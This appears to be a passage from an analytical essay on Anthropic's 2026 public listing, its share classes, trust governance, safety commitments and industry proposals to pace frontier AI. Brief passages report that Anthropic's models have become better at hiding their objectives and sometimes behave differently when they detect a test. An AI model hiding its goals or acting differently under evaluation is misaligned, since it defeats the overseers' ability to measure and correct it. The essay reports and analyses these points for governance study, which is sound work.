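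Anthropic reasons that a company that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed. It argued that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that a promise the company would not keep is worse than an honest account of its limits. But it warned that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so a retreat by Anthropic could lead them to retreat too.

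The argument about rivals has a flaw when every developer uses it. In an invented example, five developers each create a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Four of them together create a risk of about 3.9 per cent, and the fifth raises it to only 4.9 per cent, an increase that its managers might accept. But all five can reason in the same way, and together they are responsible for the whole 4.9 per cent. Pausing alone may also achieve more than Kaplan suggests. In Gan's race model, one lab that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would.

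Anthropic added a check on this kind of reasoning. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the company's board and an outside trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on the dangers other developers already create. Anthropic therefore has to persuade people who do not run the company day to day, whereas OpenAI promised to tell the public about an adjustment.

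On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up.

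Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to build AI that helps build better AI, and he notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The signatories' conclusion is harder to prove, because a company can pursue a dangerous goal with more or less care.

Amodei addressed doubts about the company's resolve when trading opened the next day. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", NPR reported. His statement goes further than the written policy, which no longer commits Anthropic to pause if its rivals carry on.

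### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). More autonomous systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to control it. Anthropic added that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

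Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Shavell's model implies that liability cannot give a company, however rich, enough reason to prevent harm on that scale. An insurer that caps its cover at a few billion dollars also has no financial reason to care about losses above the cap, which weakens the argument that capital brings insurers who monitor the company.

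Readers disagreed about how frank the warnings were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest a company had ever made before going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, because few other companies have any reason to mention human extinction, so even an understated warning about it would be unusual.

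Gadinis (2026) reports in *Berkeley Law professor* that Anthropic's founders also told investors they had held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Outsiders cannot check how much revenue the company gave up. Anthropic had also chosen not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The company lost some sales as a result, but it also saved money and avoided the kind of scandal that Grok's image tools caused.

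A dispute with the US government is better evidence, because Anthropic kept its rule and visibly lost an important customer. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal court upheld the label in September. But the rule covered how a customer could use a working product, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a fault in a model it wanted to sell.

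### Who holds the votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's prospectus gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Gadinis notes that in July 2026 a Delaware court confirmed that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus on shareholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation "must balance" it against other interests. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would therefore have a good defence in court.

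The company divides its shares into five classes, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
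| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares in the filing that they generally could not change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders' special share disappears only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

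Investors lost formal power when Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that before the listing, shareholders who had bought preferred stock in funding rounds elected one director of their own. Outside investors now elect no directors. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither has a general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

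The trust is meant to be independent, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz says the group looks well suited to governing a company but does not look as if it was chosen for its knowledge of AI safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

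The listing did make the trust easier to study. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, complained that the trust's terms were still secret. Anthropic then had to publish the trust agreement and its main financing contracts as part of the filing. Raising money from public investors thus brought scrutiny, even though those investors got almost no control.

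### How the trust could be overruled

Anthropic's founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust. According to NPR, this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz, describing the same weakness, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

The original design gave this power to investors. In 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). If NPR's account is right, a single founder can now block changes to the trust that everyone else wants. But the trust is least secure when the founders all support a release that the trustees oppose, which is also when it would matter most.

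Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, gave NPR an example. The trustees might want to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and the founders and employees could "ally" against them. The founders and employees might not need to act, because trustees who know they could lose their powers may hesitate to use them.

Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma found that to do so, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares, excluding the founders' special share. They must have held their shares for a year and must keep them until the case ends.

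The filings allow a rough estimate of what this would cost. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a charitable fund, so it has about 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83. Amazon, Google and the fund together hold about a third of the shares, and theirs carry no votes. Ten per cent of the remaining shares would cost around $90 billion. An investor who bought in the November offering could not qualify before November 2027.

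Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance the interests they must consider. A large pension fund could easily meet that condition, but to win it would have to show that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, or had done so in bad faith. Judges are therefore unlikely to decide whether a model needed another month of testing.

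### Who could delay a release

Sharma explains that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first judge whether a risk assessment and the plan based on it are adequate. Before each release, an internal team checks whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. Its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

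The trustees cannot directly order a delay. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, the prospectus gives them no role in daily management or in setting strategy. They can advise, refuse to approve a risk report that relies on rivals' behaviour, or replace the four directors they elected. Those directors could outvote the other three if they all agreed. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that sends a disputed release to the board, so the directors might have to discover the dispute themselves.

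OpenAI has a clearer rule. In October 2025, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, who was reviewing the restructuring, so it cannot drop them as easily as a company can rewrite its safety framework.

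In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict of interest where it matters most. Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, is only an observer on the board of the business.

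OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about any of these powers. A safety committee that halted a popular model could face a revolt like the one that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, although an independent review found that that dispute was about a breakdown in trust, not safety.

### Who could punish the delay

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public on 19 November, the largest offering on record, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Counting extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, it expected to keep about $117 billion. Adding that to the $131 billion it held in October would bring its total to about $248 billion.

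Sharma proposes that boards test their safety promises by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could pass that test easily. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so even if a delay wiped out all its sales for three months, it would lose less than 7 per cent of its cash. The payments it must make in the year from September, mostly for computing power, come to $70.7 billion, or less than a third of its cash. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the long run and can do so only if revenue keeps growing.

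Suppliers have some power to punish slow growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie part of its promised funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. But after Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, it could withhold only the remaining $10 billion of that funding, equal to about 4 per cent of Anthropic's cash. The listing therefore weakened this source of pressure. Zinner also cautions that such contractual rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

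Public shareholders cannot vote out the managers, but they can sell their shares, so Tallarita expects the share price to put pressure on safety decisions. There was a hint of this in October, when Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 per cent on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The fall came after the company reported that quarterly revenue had grown by 45 per cent, which Mowshowitz considered slow by Anthropic's standards. The same percentage fall today would remove about $56 billion from its market value.

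A fall like that would make the people who build the models poorer. The employees' $232 billion of shares averages about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, who each have more than $20 billion, the average for the other employees is nearer $17 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. A 10 per cent fall would cost the average employee millions of dollars.

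This makes Tallarita's argument plausible, but the pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drug companies, and Gadinis argues that it offers them trust and predictability. A serious failure could drive these customers away and cost employees as much as a delay would. The share price is likely to make Anthropic more cautious about faults that customers would notice, but less cautious when a delay is certain and the danger is remote or falls on people who aren't customers.

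In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. The record sale shows that any such discount was small enough for Anthropic to accept. It does not show how the same investors will react to a delayed release, since most of them have not yet borne the cost of one.

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June but has delayed it, so its managers do not yet face a daily share price that reacts to their decisions. The company has also not had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. But it still needs to satisfy the investors who will fund its next round.

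### Shareholder votes at other companies

Shareholders at older technology companies have tried to influence AI through resolutions at annual meetings, which are usually not binding on the board. In December 2023, about 21 per cent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risk that its AI would spread misinformation. Similar proposals in 2024 received about 18 per cent at Alphabet and 17 per cent at Meta.

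The last two figures understate support among outside investors. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, so 17 per cent of the total was roughly 44 per cent of the votes he did not control. At Alphabet, where the two founders held about 51 per cent, the equivalent figure was about 37 per cent. The proposals would have failed even if every other shareholder had supported them.

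But founder control is only part of the explanation. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its shareholders still cast nearly four-fifths of their votes against the proposal. Some may have thought Microsoft already reported enough, but the result gives little reason to think that shareholders with full voting rights would force a developer to be careful.

Shareholders who lose a vote can still be right about a risk. According to Reuters, Meta had for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. That cost fell on all of Meta's shareholders.

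Investors have generally accepted founder control as a condition of owning these companies. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, so buyers have had little financial reason to object.

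At Anthropic, the same structure could protect a safety decision from impatient shareholders or a reckless one from worried shareholders, depending on the founders and trustees. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promised to assess itself against its public purpose every year, with comments from the trust. This will give the public some help in judging the founders and trustees, but Anthropic chooses the measures itself. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's system, partly because the company admits that it does not monitor all uses of its models and that the models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

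### Proposals to slow down together

Leaders of both companies say they would prefer a slower race. In the week of Anthropic's listing, Altman told a *New York Times* conference that the "race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad and that more caution was needed. Amodei had argued in September that developers should pace their most advanced models. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will carry out only one part of that plan by itself, admitting outside evaluators, and the rest depends on the whole industry.

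OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

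Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company can calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability p to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. Over N words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A better model might give each one a probability of 1 in 5, for a perplexity of 5. A limit would set a minimum perplexity, and developers could not go below it without stronger safeguards.

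Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

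These objections are to the measure, not to the idea of a joint limit. Anthropic gave up something by publishing figures that rivals can use, but exchanging proposals is still a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Neither company would be bound until they agreed on a measure, who checks it, and what happens to a developer that exceeds the limit.

Checking may be the hardest part, because the models that matter most could be ones a developer has built but not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can collapse if a company can hide an unreleased AI system for too long. METR already works with both companies and could do this checking if they allowed it. Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers would have to accept similar checks before Anthropic's condition of an industry-wide slowdown was met.
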